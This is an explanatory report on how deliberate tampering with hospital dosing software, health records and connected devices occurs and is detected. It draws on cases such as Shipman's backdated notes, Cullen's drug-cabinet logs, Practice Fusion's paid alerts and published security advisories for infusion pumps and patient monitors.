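# Detecting subtle tampering in clinical dosing and electronic health record software

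## What is subtle tampering, and where in the medication process could it occur?

Hospitals prescribe and give medicines largely through software. The central program is the electronic health record (EHR), which holds patients' charts, takes clinicians' orders and exchanges data with drug cabinets, infusion pumps and laboratory systems. Tampering is a deliberate change to those data, to a device's settings or to the software itself, made without authority or in order to deceive. It is subtle when the result still looks like ordinary care, as with a wrong but plausible dose or a warning that has stopped appearing.

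In its glossary, NIST, the US standards institute, defines *tampering* as both intentional and unauthorised. Hospitals need a slightly wider definition, because a nurse with permission to chart doses could chart one that nobody gave. The deception makes this tampering even though the nurse's account allowed the entry.

Mistakes and malfunctions can leave the same traces as tampering. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) defines a medication error as a preventable event that may lead to inappropriate use of a medicine or to harm. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), the US rule for reporting device problems, defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and lists user error as a separate cause of harm. Tampering differs from both because it is intentional,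 but neither definition mentions intent and no field in a medical record stores it.

Tampering damages integrity. Under the US Department of Health and Human Services rules, *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2013), data have integrity if nobody has altered or destroyed them in an unauthorised manner. Software, too, has integrity when it is as its authorised authors left it. Confidentiality means that data are kept from unauthorised people, and availability means that authorised people can reach them when they need to. The law requires hospitals to protect all three properties, but *Understanding the Risks and Benefits of Implementing AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Systems* describes regulation in most countries as focused on confidentiality, with concern about false data in patient records developing more recently.

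### One order, from entry to chart

Suppose a physician orders a continuous drug infusion for an inpatient at 10 units an hour. Shermock and colleagues describe the route such an order takes in large US hospitals and at Helsinki University Hospital. At each step, it matters which system holds the data, who may change them, and whether there is an independent record, meaning one based on a separate observation rather than a copy of the order.

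The physician fills in a structured form in the EHR, often starting from an order set, a template for a particular diagnosis. Prescribers can change the order, and the staff who maintain the templates can change what the form offers. At this point, the only evidence outside the EHR that the physician meant 10 is the physician's memory and whatever colleagues heard.

Clinical decision support then checks the order against the patient's allergies, other medicines and kidney function. This is the part of the EHR that warns, advises or suggests orders while a clinician works. Specialist staff maintain the rules it uses. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) reports that at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, anyone who edited a rule had to record the change and the reason in a separate database. That database was the independent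 record of the rules, but it turned out to have gaps.

In US hospitals, a pharmacist reviews nearly every order before the drug leaves the pharmacy or cabinet, checking the dose, route and duration against the patient's age, weight, kidney function and other medicines. In Helsinki in 2023, pharmacists reviewed only selected orders on some units, mostly after the fact. The review adds a second trained person who may well question the dose. The pharmacist judges the order independently, but relies on the EHR for both the order and the patient's details.

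During dispensing, a drug cabinet on the ward, linked to the EHR, releases the medicine to a nurse once a pharmacist has approved the order. An override allows urgent drugs, such as antidotes, to be released without that approval. If the pharmacy mixes the infusion, staff scan the drug and the diluent, and many US hospitals also photograph or weigh the product. Pharmacy staff and nurses both add to the dispensing records. Counting the physical stock provides a further check.

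At the bedside, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's barcode, and the EHR compares the scan with the order and logs the dose. A match shows that the right patient is about to get the drug on the order, but not that the order itself is right. This is why Shermock and colleagues call the pharmacist's earlier review a crucial defensive step.

The infusion runs through a smart pump, which checks the programmed dose against a drug library, the hospital's stored list of drugs, concentrations and dose limits. The nurse can type in the settings by hand, or the EHR can supply them. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* (Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat, 2023) describes the second method in an 11-hospital system in the American Midwest. There, the barcode scan sends the approved order to a specific channel on the pump, and the nurse reviews and accepts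 the values on its screen. The pump later returns time-stamped data on drug, dose, volume and duration for the nurse to accept into the chart.

Automatic programming removes about 86% of the keystrokes needed to program a pump, and with them many slips. It also makes a match between the order and the pump weaker evidence that the order is right. A nurse who types 10 has read the order and had a chance to doubt it. When the EHR sends the 10, the pump's starting value matches the order even if the order is wrong. A US hospital manager quoted in *Optimising ePrescribing in hospitals through the interoperability of systems and processes* described the nurse's remaining task as "click and say, yes, I accept". The pump's log is more informative about what happens after the infusion starts, because it records rate changes and exact stop times that hand charting often misses.

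While the drug runs, bedside monitors and the laboratory measure the patient, and many of the results reach the EHR automatically. These measurements are independent of the order, so if the infusion is wrong, they may reflect the dose the patient actually received, though illness also affects them. Nurses and physicians add notes, which they can amend later. Investigators can look for such amendments in the EHR's audit trail, a time-stamped record of who viewed or changed what.

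The order passes many checks, but several of them rely on the same EHR. Fewer sources can contradict the EHR: the stock count, the pump log, the laboratory sample, the patient's condition and what the staff remember. Comparing independently kept records of the same event is called reconciliation, and hospitals can do more of it in some wards than in others. In the system that Giuliano and colleagues describe, the link between pumps and the EHR did not extend to operating areas, and staff did not use it in resuscitations.

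### Why a small change is hard to see

An altered dose can go unnoticed because it comes with no demand and interrupts nobody's work. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a hospital's records and demand payment, so the hospital knows at once. *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps* reports that Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center paid $17,000 in 2016 to get its data back. A theft can stay hidden for longer, but stolen data often surface when somebody tries to profit from them. In 2020, attackers posted data from the research company ExecuPharm on public web pages after the company refused to pay a ransom.

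Some of the best measurements of how long a small change can go unnoticed come from accidents. Wright and colleagues studied the failure of an alert that reminded clinicians to order a yearly thyroid test for patients on a heart-rhythm drug. In November 2009, a change to the drug's internal code stopped the alert from appearing for newly treated patients. Patients already on the drug still triggered it, so the daily number of alerts fell gradually. One of the investigators found the fault by chance in February 2013 while demonstrating the system. By then, about 9,800 of the roughly 33,300 alerts that a statistical model predicted had failed to appear.

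The team then plotted the firing rates of all 201 active alerts and found another that had stopped firing, a reminder to screen two-year-olds for lead. Somebody had edited the rule, apparently by mistake, and the alert did not fire for 850 days. The change database had no record of the edit. There was an automatic audit log, but because of a software fault it did not show the dates or order of the changes, and the investigators had to restore old backup tapes to see what the rule had looked like. They never established why the rule was edited.

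By contrast, a software upgrade at the same hospital set off reminders indiscriminately, including one suggesting mammograms for a healthy two-month-old boy. Many users complained immediately, and the hospital fixed the fault within days. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the physicians responsible for hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and only six from reviewing reports on how the alerts performed. The sample was small and not representative, but the results fit the pattern in these cases that people report warnings that make no sense but seldom report missing ones.

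A missing alert is an extreme example because it leaves nothing on the screen to notice. A pharmacist and a nurse still see a changed order, so these durations do not apply to changed doses. There is little research to fill this gap. *Ensuring data integrity of healthcare information in the era of digital health*, a review of the field, calls alteration of data "more subtle" than other attacks and notes that little has been published on it in healthcare.

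### Where a change can come from

An insider, such as a nurse, pharmacist, physician, or technician who maintains the software's rules, has a valid account. The audit trail will show a real name beside a permitted action, so investigators have to ask whether the patient's care called for it. An outsider isn't authorized to use the system, so the intrusion may leave its own traces before any record changes. If the outsider uses a stolen account, however, the entries carry an employee's name, and that employee becomes the first suspect.

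The remaining source is suppliers and their software. Here the hospital accepts the change deliberately, as an upgrade, a new drug list or a connection to an outside service. Nearly all such changes are well meant, but 18 of the 29 officers in the survey said that EHR upgrades had contributed to malfunctions. In another of the Boston cases, an external service that sorts drugs into classes failed after a server restart, and one alert appeared 94,343 times in 19 days instead of the expected 24,751. Users noticed almost at once, but the teams involved needed several weeks to find the cause.

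Giuliano and colleagues describe a less obvious example. Nurses reported that orders no longer filled in the rate on their pumps. Their coworkers dismissed the idea that recent upgrades to the pharmacy system and the EHR were to blame, and no one investigated until the nurses supplied pump data showing 80 to 90 failures over the previous two months and more than 900 in the first two weeks of the current month. The upgrades had caused a malfunction, but staff would probably be just as reluctant at first to suspect a deliberate change that arrived with an upgrade.

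AI agents do not fit neatly under any of these headings. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, and some of those tools can now change clinical records. They usually do this through FHIR, a standard format and interface for reading and writing health records that the major EHR vendors support. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on physicians' tasks, shows the distinction that matters for tampering. Some requests search for laboratory results or notes and leave the record unchanged, while others create something new in it, such as a medication order. The federal definition of "access" covers both reading and writing, so it is useful to have the narrower term "write access", which means permission to create, change or delete data.

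An AI agent that can write to health records acts through a valid account, as an insider does, but a supplier built it. It is unclear how many hospitals have granted such access. Ghafouri (2026) states in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* that clinical agents now work inside health records and place orders, but much of the work cited for this is benchmarks. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) mapped 557 studies in *Agentic AI in medicine* and found that public benchmarks, simulations and retrospective data still dominate.

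### Evidence, and how to judge an alarm

A change to an order or a record can leave four kinds of evidence. The first is device data, which pumps, cabinets and monitors log themselves. The second is the EHR's audit trail, which records who did what. The third is orders or access that differ from past practice, such as a dose rarely given to similar patients or an employee opening charts on a ward where they do not work. The fourth is patient outcomes, which take the longest to appear but can reveal harm even when the records are all consistent.

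Any method that searches this evidence will miss some cases and flag some innocent ones. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the method flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Neither figure means much alone, since a program that flagged every order would have perfect sensitivity. Ghafouri therefore scores a checker by how much more often it flags a faulty record than a correct copy of the same record.

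The base rate, which is how common the real thing is to begin with, decides what an alarm is worth. Take an invented hospital with 100,000 orders a month, of which 10 are the work of a tamperer, and a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 9 of the 10 altered orders and about 1,000 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. In general, with sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of flags that are real is

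*s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

For rare events, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the sensitivity. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would catch one more true case. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 100 false flags, and one flag in twelve would be real.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that one large teaching hospital had 38,409 alerts for very severe drug interactions between 2019 and 2021, and that prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. An override does not prove that an alert was false, but when pharmacists reviewed overrides, they saw reason to recommend something to the prescriber in only 3.2% of cases.

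## Which deliberate changes to records and software are publicly documented, and how were they found?

Nobody knows how common tampering is in hospitals. The public record contains a handful of cases, most of them from criminal courts. In the best documented ones, the accused was either a person with a valid account or the company that wrote the software, rather than an outside intruder.

### Backdated entries in a doctor's own records

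Harold Shipman, a family doctor who practised alone in Hyde, near Manchester, was convicted in January 2000 of murdering 15 patients. One of them, Winifred Mellor, aged 73, died on 11 May 1998. That afternoon, Shipman typed a note into her computerised record and dated it ten months earlier. It said she had complained of chest pains, which would have made her sudden death seem less strange. *Shipman 'altered file after killing'* (Herbert, 1999) reported from the trial that a detective had confronted Shipman with evidence that the entry was made hours before he claimed to have found her body.

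The evidence rested on the difference between the date shown beside the note, which the user could set, and the date on which the computer had saved it. A gap between the two did not prove deceit, because honest doctors also have reasons to enter an earlier date, for instance when they write up yesterday's home visit. Shipman relied on this in court. The Independent's *Shipman admits to changing records*, a later report from the same trial, describes Shipman admitting to backdating entries for two patients. Shipman told the jury that a full history would be needed if a patient later went to a consultant, that it helped in searching for treatments that had worked, and that other doctors did the same. For one patient, Shipman said, the backdated blood pressure readings came from a small piece of paper. Mellor's note was so damaging because it was written on the day of the death and supplied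 a medical history for it.

Sources conflict on whether Shipman knew that the computer kept the true dates. Kelman (2009) writes in the law journal article *Web of evidence* that the operating system kept several hidden logs of amendment dates without Shipman's knowledge. Shipman testified that he had known since August 1993, through local and national user groups for the software, that an audit trail could detect backdating. Kelman was writing a decade later and misdates the conviction to 2003. Shipman had a motive for claiming the knowledge, because a doctor who knew about the log would seem less likely to have used backdating to hide a murder. They could both be right if Shipman knew about the medical software's audit function but not the operating system's logs. If his testimony was true, the audit trail did not deter him from backdating records.

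It did not raise an alarm either. The Shipman Inquiry's *The Police Investigation of March 1998* (2003) describes how people suspected Shipman before Mellor died. On 24 March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a doctor at the practice across the road, told the coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. Shipman had signed 16 cremation forms in three months, while Reynolds's practice, with about three times as many patients, had seen 14 deaths in that time. Statisticians later repeated this rough comparison with far more data.

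The police asked the local health authority for help, and its medical adviser, Alan Banks, read 14 sets of patient records. Banks looked for features the deaths shared and checked whether the causes of death were broadly compatible with the medical histories. Thirteen of the 14 patients were women, and Shipman had been present around the time of death in ten cases, but Banks saw no pattern and reassured the police. They closed the case on 17 April. Shipman then killed three more patients, including Mellor.

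The inquiry concluded that Banks knew and respected Shipman and could not take the suspicion seriously. A more sceptical reader would probably have done better with those records. But checking a death against the patient's history is a weak test when the suspect wrote the history, because he can invent an illness that fits the death. In July 1998 the police opened a second investigation, starting with the death of Kathleen Grundy, whose will Shipman had forged. That investigation uncovered the false entry in Mellor's records, which was two months old when the investigation began.

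Two weeks after the conviction, the member of Parliament Brian Iddon asked the health secretary to look at ways to prevent doctors from changing computer records retrospectively. The minister John Denham replied, according to Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, that computer records must have an audit trail covering every change and deletion, so that the original record can always be re-created. The government's minimum standards for family doctors' systems already required one, and the latest version dated from October 1999. Denham did not suggest a way to prevent changes, and preventing them altogether would have been impractical because doctors have to correct mistakes and write up late notes. He also did not say who would check the trail if nobody suspected anything.

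### Drug-cabinet and access logs in the Cullen case

Charles Cullen, a nurse who worked at nine hospitals in New Jersey and Pennsylvania over 16 years, is serving a life sentence for murdering 29 patients. False entries are less central to this case than to Shipman's. Cullen used ordinary hospital systems under his real name, and their logs recorded his actions fairly accurately.

At Somerset Medical Center in New Jersey, Cullen's last employer, the drug cabinets had logged requests for medicines that nobody had prescribed for the patients concerned, and the record system had logged Cullen opening the charts of patients assigned to other nurses. US Deadly Events' *1988 –June 11-June 18, 2003, hospital/nursing home (Cullen) poisonings, NJ, PA*, an online chronicle and not a strong source, places both findings soon after 18 June 2003. Neither log was suspicious by itself, since nurses request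 drugs and open charts all day. The cabinet log became informative when compared with the patients' orders, a simple case of reconciliation, and the access log when compared with nurses' patient assignments.

The case reached the police through a call to the state poison centre, according to Charles Graeber, a journalist who wrote a book about Cullen. He described the call in a 2013 WFDD radio interview, *Pretending to Be a Good Nurse, Serial Killer Targeted Patients*. Somerset had noticed patients collapsing without explanation, and one of its pharmacists phoned the centre for help calculating the patients' drug levels. The staff who took the call realised they might be hearing about murders. The centre's director, Steven Marcus, told the hospital that the calls were on tape and that the centre would report the matter if the hospital did not.

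When detectives asked for the cabinet's records, Graeber says, the hospital told them that the system erased its data after two months, which would have left no cabinet records for any of the deaths they were investigating. Much later they telephoned the manufacturer, which said it kept the data indefinitely. Graeber considers this the breakthrough in the case. The hospital told Graeber that it had cooperated fully, and in a statement printed with ProPublica's *MuckReads Podcast* it strongly disagreed with the book's portrayal of the institution and its employees.

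In 1991, long before the Somerset logs, the head of security at Cullen's first hospital compared nurses' shifts with a series of unexplained incidents and came to suspect Cullen most. The local police chief told the hospital to handle it internally. The hospital eventually stopped offering Cullen shifts, and within weeks Cullen was applying for work at the next one. Years later a Pennsylvania hospital dismissed Cullen for mishandling medicines but agreed to give neutral references. Its managers privately warned some neighbouring hospitals but not Somerset, where Cullen went on to kill at least 16 people.

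Hospitals failed to connect these events sooner, partly because they were afraid of being sued. In December 2003 the Lawrence Journal-World's *Hospital secrecy rules may figure in patient killings* reported that hospitals told one another little about nurses they had dismissed. Somerset's chief medical officer said that hospitals had no duty to report a dismissal unless a court had convicted the person of a crime. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, noted that no tracking or disclosure system had followed Cullen from one employer to the next. Each hospital saw only part of the pattern and had good reasons to explain it away. Graeber notes that Cullen also made many routine medication errors, which were hard to tell apart from the deliberate acts. Few managers could imagine that a colleague was killing patients.

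New Jersey later passed a law to strengthen such reporting, but Marcus doubts that it is enough. When asked in 2025 whether someone could be doing the same today, Marcus answered "yes, absolutely" (Kane, 2025, *Does NJ do enough to protect hospital patients?*).

### An alert that a drug company paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, supplied EHR software to doctors across the United States. In January 2020 it admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid manufacturer and agreed to pay $145 million to end criminal and civil investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The company had asked the manufacturer for nearly $1 million to create a decision-support alert about pain, which both companies expected to lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The manufacturer's marketing department paid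 for the alert and had a say in its design. Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020), a law firm's summary, notes that the settlement identifies the manufacturer only as "Pharma Co. X".

The criminal part of Practice Fusion's settlement, with a fine of $25,398,300, covers the opioid alert. The civil part, about $118.6 million, also covers 13 other arrangements in which drug companies allegedly paid for alerts meant to raise sales of their products. According to the government, drug companies helped choose the guidelines behind the alerts, set the criteria for when an alert would appear and in some cases drafted the wording. These remain allegations, apart from what the company admitted in the criminal case.

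This counts as tampering because it deceived doctors, even though a supplier is entitled to change its own product. They believed that they were reading neutral medical advice, and some of the alerts did not reflect accepted medical standards. The software kept its integrity in the strict sense defined earlier, because it was exactly as its authorised authors had left it. A hospital that compared its installed copy with the supplier's would have found them identical.

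A customer's audit trail would have looked just as normal. If a doctor opened the chart of a patient who was in pain and met the alert's criteria, read the alert and signed a prescription, the trail would accurately show a clinician with a valid login making a plausible order for a patient with a relevant complaint. The improper influence came before the software reached the clinic, and nobody altered anything afterwards. Comparing customers would not have helped much either if they used the same alerts.

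The key evidence was at the supplier and concerned the payment and the marketing department's part in the design. A customer might still have noticed that an alert's advice departed from published guidelines, but only by reviewing the medical content of the rules, which is not part of logging. Outside certification was no safeguard either. The government alleged that Practice Fusion obtained certification for several versions of its software by hiding from the certifying body that they did not meet all the requirements.

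Doctors wrote prescriptions after seeing company-influenced alerts between 2014 and 2019. Crowell & Moring's *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government's Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification* (2020) reports that federal prosecutors in Vermont led the criminal investigation and shared the civil one with colleagues in California and Washington. The Justice Department's announcement mentions no doctor or hospital that had noticed the company's influence on the alerts, and it gives no estimate of how many prescriptions the alerts caused. An audit trail cannot distinguish those prescriptions from ones that doctors would have written anyway.

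The settlement requires Practice Fusion, the supplier, to get approval from an independent oversight organisation before introducing any sponsored alert. The company also had to publish documents about its conduct on a website.

### Transplant criteria in Houston

A recent case resembles a changed medication order more closely, though no court has decided it. *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients' medical records*, a February 2026 announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, reports five charges against John Stevenson Bynon Jr., who directed abdominal organ transplantation at a Memorial Hermann hospital in Houston. A national database holds each waiting patient's donor criteria, such as the age and weight of donors whose organs the patient could accept. Prosecutors allege that Bynon entered false information that left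 patients on the waiting list but unable to receive an offer. Patients, families and other members of the care team allegedly did not know.

The changes were small. *Memorial Hermann doctor admitted to altering transplant list, records show* (Miller, 2024) describes a federal inspection report in which one patient's maximum donor age had been changed from 80 years to eight, and another's minimum donor weight from 15 pounds to 150. Inspectors reviewed 14 patients' records in April 2024 and found improper changes in 12, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New details emerge in Memorial Hermann transplant probe*. One set of criteria required a donor under six years old who weighed at least 70 pounds. Very few children that young weigh that much, and comparing the age and weight limits could have flagged the problem.

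The second patient's weight limit changed in 2018. The hospital says it first learned of the problem from the national organ transplant network on 22 March 2024, so at least one change had gone unreported for more than five years. Houston Landing's *Memorial Hermann doctor accused of secretly blocking liver transplants* reports that a complaint prompted the hospital's investigation. Staff may have had reasons to keep quiet before that. Becker's Hospital Review's *Memorial Hermann sanctioned after surgeon altered transplant database* reports that the network cited "a culture of intimidation and retaliation for reporting potential problems" when it sanctioned the hospital in 2025.

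The indictment covers five patients and the year to March 2024. The Independent's *Houston doctor indicted on charges he falsified records* reports that one patient could not receive liver offers for about 149 days and another for about 69. Three of the five died, and two received livers at other hospitals. These figures do not establish that the changes caused the deaths, because patients waiting for a liver are often gravely ill and may not receive a suitable offer anyway.

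Bynon does not dispute making the changes. In a motion to dismiss the charges, the surgeon argues that the five patients were not healthy enough for a transplant and that the changes kept them on the active list until they improved. The motion describes this as consistent with guidance issued during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to ABC13's *Former surgeon accused of altering patient records* (2026). Patients who are too ill usually get a formal review and an inactive status, which colleagues can see. The case was still before the federal court in August 2026, as Parker, Saavedra and Martinez (2026) reported in *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records*. The data can show which numbers changed and who changed them, but the two sides disagree over whether the new numbers were false statements or medical judgement. The hospital has since restricted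 access to the database and now has a second person validate each entry.

Falsified research data can mislead doctors about a drug even if no one alters a patient's chart. *Florida doctor, staff members convicted of falsifying clinical trials* (Weaver, 2026) reports that a Florida doctor and several research-centre employees were convicted in November 2026 of falsifying data in trials of new drugs.

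### Who noticed, and which cases stay hidden

In three of the four main cases, a person became suspicious before anyone examined the decisive log. Reynolds went to the coroner, the poison centre's staff pressed Somerset, and someone in Houston complained. No automatic alarm started any of these investigations. But two of the suspicions came partly from data. Reynolds had counted cremation forms, and the Somerset pharmacist was trying to make sense of laboratory results. Both had noticed something in the patients' outcomes, which the suspect could not edit. Investigators turned to the computer logs later, when they knew whose entries to read and what to compare them with.

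The known cases are only the ones that somebody found, so they do not show that suspicious colleagues usually catch tampering or that logs usually confirm it. In a hypothetical region with 100 cases of tampering, 20 cause sudden deaths and 80 cause slower harm or none. If investigators uncover half of the first group and one in twenty of the second, 14 cases become public, and 10 of them involve sudden deaths. Judging from the public cases, people would think that about 70% of tampering kills suddenly, when the true share is 20%.

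Cullen's case is an example of this distortion. Investigators have definitely identified one victim from his roughly five years at the first hospital and 16 from his last months at Somerset. Yet Cullen spoke of harming patients at the first hospital several times a week. Graeber's explanation is that Somerset still had charts, cabinet data and bodies that pathologists could examine, whereas almost no records survived from the first hospital. The total may therefore be far too low. *Detective's efforts to identify victims of serial killer Charles Cullen shut down* (Kane, 2025) reports that there could be dozens or even hundreds of uncounted victims, and that a detective who tried to identify more says superiors stopped the work.

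The same pattern may hold between countries. *Brave Clarice*, a review of serial killings by healthcare workers, cites a study of 90 prosecutions, which were most common in places with advanced health systems, such as the United States and Germany. Such killings may be more common there, or they may be detected more often because those countries keep better records and have more laboratories. Prosecutions may also overcount killings, since some convictions of nurses remain in dispute.

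Less dramatic offences are probably missing from the public record in larger numbers. In *Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics*, Knight, May and colleagues (2022) describe the theft of drugs from hospitals as frequent but often undetected. Some of them work for a company that sells detection software, so they have an interest in saying this. But the claim is plausible, because a thief who falsifies a dose record to hide a missing vial may not cause a death that would make a colleague suspicious.

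The durations, five years in Houston and about five at Practice Fusion, are also biased because they come only from cases that ended. The longest-lasting cases are the most likely to be still running, and their full length isn't known yet. None of the four main cases involved an outsider who broke into a system to change a patient's treatment. Such attacks may be rare, or hospitals may have recorded them as errors and malfunctions.

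## What do the security warnings about pumps and patient monitors show?

The evidence that an outsider could change a patient's treatment comes from flaws that security researchers have repeatedly found in infusion pumps and patient monitors, and from the official warnings that followed. In most of these warnings, the agency or manufacturer says it knows of no attack on a patient.

### Infusion pumps

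On 31 July 2015 the FDA strongly encouraged hospitals to stop using the Symbiq, a general-purpose infusion pump made by Hospira. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Hospira Symbiq Infusion System* (2015), Hospira and an independent researcher had confirmed that someone could reach the pump through a hospital's network and change the dose, which could give a patient too much or too little of a drug. Finkle (2015), reporting for Reuters, identified the researcher as Billy Rios. Neither the FDA nor Hospira knew of any harm to patients or of any unauthorised access to a Symbiq in a healthcare setting.

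Hospira had already stopped making the Symbiq pump for unrelated reasons. The FDA advised hospitals to disconnect their remaining Symbiqs from the network while they arranged replacements, but warned that staff would then have to update the drug library on each pump by hand. Manual updates are slow and make typing errors more likely. A hospital that followed the advice accepted a higher risk of these everyday errors to reduce the risk of a network attack, which nobody had yet seen happen.

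In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security warned of security flaws in the Medfusion 4000, a wireless syringe pump made by Smiths Medical. Scott Gayou, a security engineer at Garmin, had found the flaws and reported them to Smiths, according to Citeline's *Multiple Hacking Risks Found In Another Infusion Pump*. The department said hackers could change how the pump functioned and cut off its communications. Smiths answered that this was highly unlikely in a hospital because it required "a complex and an unlikely series of conditions", The HIPAA Journal reported. The department knew of no publicly available way to exploit the flaws. That assurance was narrower than the one the FDA gave about the Symbiq, because it concerned attack tools and not patients. In an update to the warning, now published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA as *Smiths Medical Medfusion 4000 Wireless Syringe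 Infusion Pump Vulnerabilities* (2017), the department told hospitals to use interim protections until they could install a patch for the eight flaws.

Patients wear insulin pumps at home, where no hospital can change the equipment for them. In June 2019 the FDA recommended that patients replace certain Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm pumps with better protected models, according to *Cybersecurity*, the FDA's web page with a dated list of device alerts. In September 2022 the FDA warned that unauthorised access to Medtronic's MiniMed 600 series pumps could lead them to deliver too much or too little insulin, though only someone near the pump could gain that access. Medtronic sent users instructions for reducing the risk.

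In August 2021, researchers at the security company McAfee described flaws in a B. Braun infusion pump that could have let an outsider change doses. B. Braun told hospitals to install newer software. That December, CISA warned that an attacker might be able to change settings on Fresenius Kabi's Agilia Connect infusion system. New software fixed most of the affected equipment, but about 1,200 pumps needed new hardware, and hospitals had to rely on temporary measures until it arrived.

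In the introduction to its list, the FDA says it knows of no listed case in which a cybersecurity incident injured or killed anyone, or in which somebody purposely targeted a device in clinical use. The list leaves out the Smiths and B. Braun warnings, so the statement does not cover them.

Fresenius Kabi recalled another of its pumps, the Ivenix, to correct several software anomalies and one cybersecurity vulnerability. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* lists the recall as Class I, the agency's most serious category, but the pumps could stay in hospitals during the correction. The short notice mentions no injuries and does not identify who found the problems. It lists the same possible effects, delayed treatment or too low a dose, for the anomalies and the vulnerability together, so an underdose alone would not have shown which had caused it.

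### The dispute over Contec's patient monitors

On 30 January 2025 the FDA and CISA warned about the CMS8000, a bedside monitor made by the Chinese company Contec. It displays vital signs such as heartbeat, blood pressure and temperature. Epsimed also sells the monitor under its own name. CISA's analysts found a backdoor in all three versions of the built-in software they examined, according to *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*. They also found that the monitor could send patients' data to an outside address.

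The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) defines a backdoor as functionality hidden from users that can let unauthorised people bypass security controls. The FDA said that someone could crash a monitor, or take control of it and corrupt its data, and could do this to every vulnerable monitor on a network at once. CISA was concerned that staff might then respond wrongly to a patient's vital signs. The FDA knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths.

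Three days later, the security company Claroty disagreed, concluding in *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* that the monitor most likely had an insecure design and no hidden backdoor. Its main evidence was that Contec and its resellers print the suspicious network address in their manuals and tell hospitals to use it when setting up central monitoring on their own networks. Claroty thought this showed a lack of malicious intent, unless further intelligence came to light.

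The manuals are good evidence that Contec did not conceal the address, but weaker evidence about its intent, since a company can disclose an address without explaining everything its product may do with it. CISA also kept its view. In late February, it added to its advisory a flaw that Claroty itself had reported, and classified that flaw as a hidden function too.

The disagreement affects whether this counts as tampering. If Contec deliberately hid a way into its monitors, it deceived its customers, much as Practice Fusion did with its paid alerts, and hospitals would have reason to distrust its other products and to ask who had used the access. If Contec's engineers were careless, there was no tampering until somebody exploited the mistake. Claroty argued that whether the access was deliberate should affect how hospitals rank the problem against other repairs, though it still wanted them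 to treat it as a priority.

The patient's risk depends on whether someone can falsify the monitor's display, and hardly at all on why that is possible. Claroty's researchers demonstrated the danger at a conference in 2022, more than two years before the official warning, by making one of the monitors show false vital signs.

Under either reading, the FDA's advice to hospitals was to use the monitors only at the bedside, with every network connection off, and to unplug any that depended on remote viewing. In July 2025, Contec released a patch that removes networking altogether. This blocks the outside access, but nurses can no longer follow the patient from a central station.

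The FDA also asked staff to look for inconsistencies between the vital signs on the screen and the patient's physical state. To reconcile the two manually, a nurse who suspects the monitor is wrong needs a source outside it, such as a pulse taken by hand or a reading from another device. Inconsistencies are easiest to spot when they are large, for example when the monitor shows no heartbeat in a patient who is awake and talking.

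### Software that carries clinical messages

Many hospitals also depend on integration engines, which few clinicians ever see. These programs receive messages from one system, convert them and pass them on to another. They are needed because a laboratory system and an EHR, for example, often store the same result in different formats. Mirth Connect, from NextGen Healthcare, is a widely used integration engine. CISA published a medical advisory about it on 1 December 2026. JVN's *CISA ICS Advisory / ICS Medical Advisory* (2026), an entry in a Japanese database of software flaws, lists that advisory alongside one for a toolkit that handles medical images.

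An earlier Mirth advisory, from September 2026, covered three flaws reported by the researcher Abhinav Agarwal. CISA said an attacker could use them to steal data or interrupt the service, and that one could expose stored logins for connected systems. It told users to install the new version. It had received no reports of public exploitation.

Agarwal described Mirth as "effectively a switchboard between healthcare systems" in The HIPAA Journal's *High Severity Vulnerabilities Identified in NextGen Healthcare Mirth Connect*. He added that a hospital may not know it has the program, because other companies build it into products that don't carry its name. Medtronic (2023) had to warn customers about flaws in Mirth because one of its data products contained it.

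In September, CISA stressed the effects on confidentiality and availability. An integration engine also matters for integrity, because its job is to alter messages. Its output normally differs in form from its input, so a simple comparison of the two files will find differences even without tampering. A hospital has to compare the clinical content instead: the patient, the drug or test, the number and the unit.

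If a laboratory result of 3.1 reached the EHR as 4.1, either through a conversion fault or because somebody changed it, the EHR's audit trail would accurately record that 4.1 had arrived. Clinicians would read 4.1, and a decision-support rule would use it in calculations. If the laboratory had kept its own record of 3.1, the hospital could find the discrepancy by comparing the two systems. Because one engine can serve many departments, this comparison can protect many patients at once.

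### How much does "no known incident" prove?

The FDA learns of incidents mainly from reports. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain problems, and clinicians and patients may report them voluntarily. Either way, someone must notice that something went wrong and then suspect interference. If a pump kept no record of logins or changed settings, an investigator would have little reason to classify an overdose as anything but a malfunction or a user's mistake.

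How much the silence means therefore depends on how many incidents would come to light if they happened. Suppose that hospitals recognise and report a share *d* of all incidents, each independently of the others. The chance that *n* incidents produce no report at all is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

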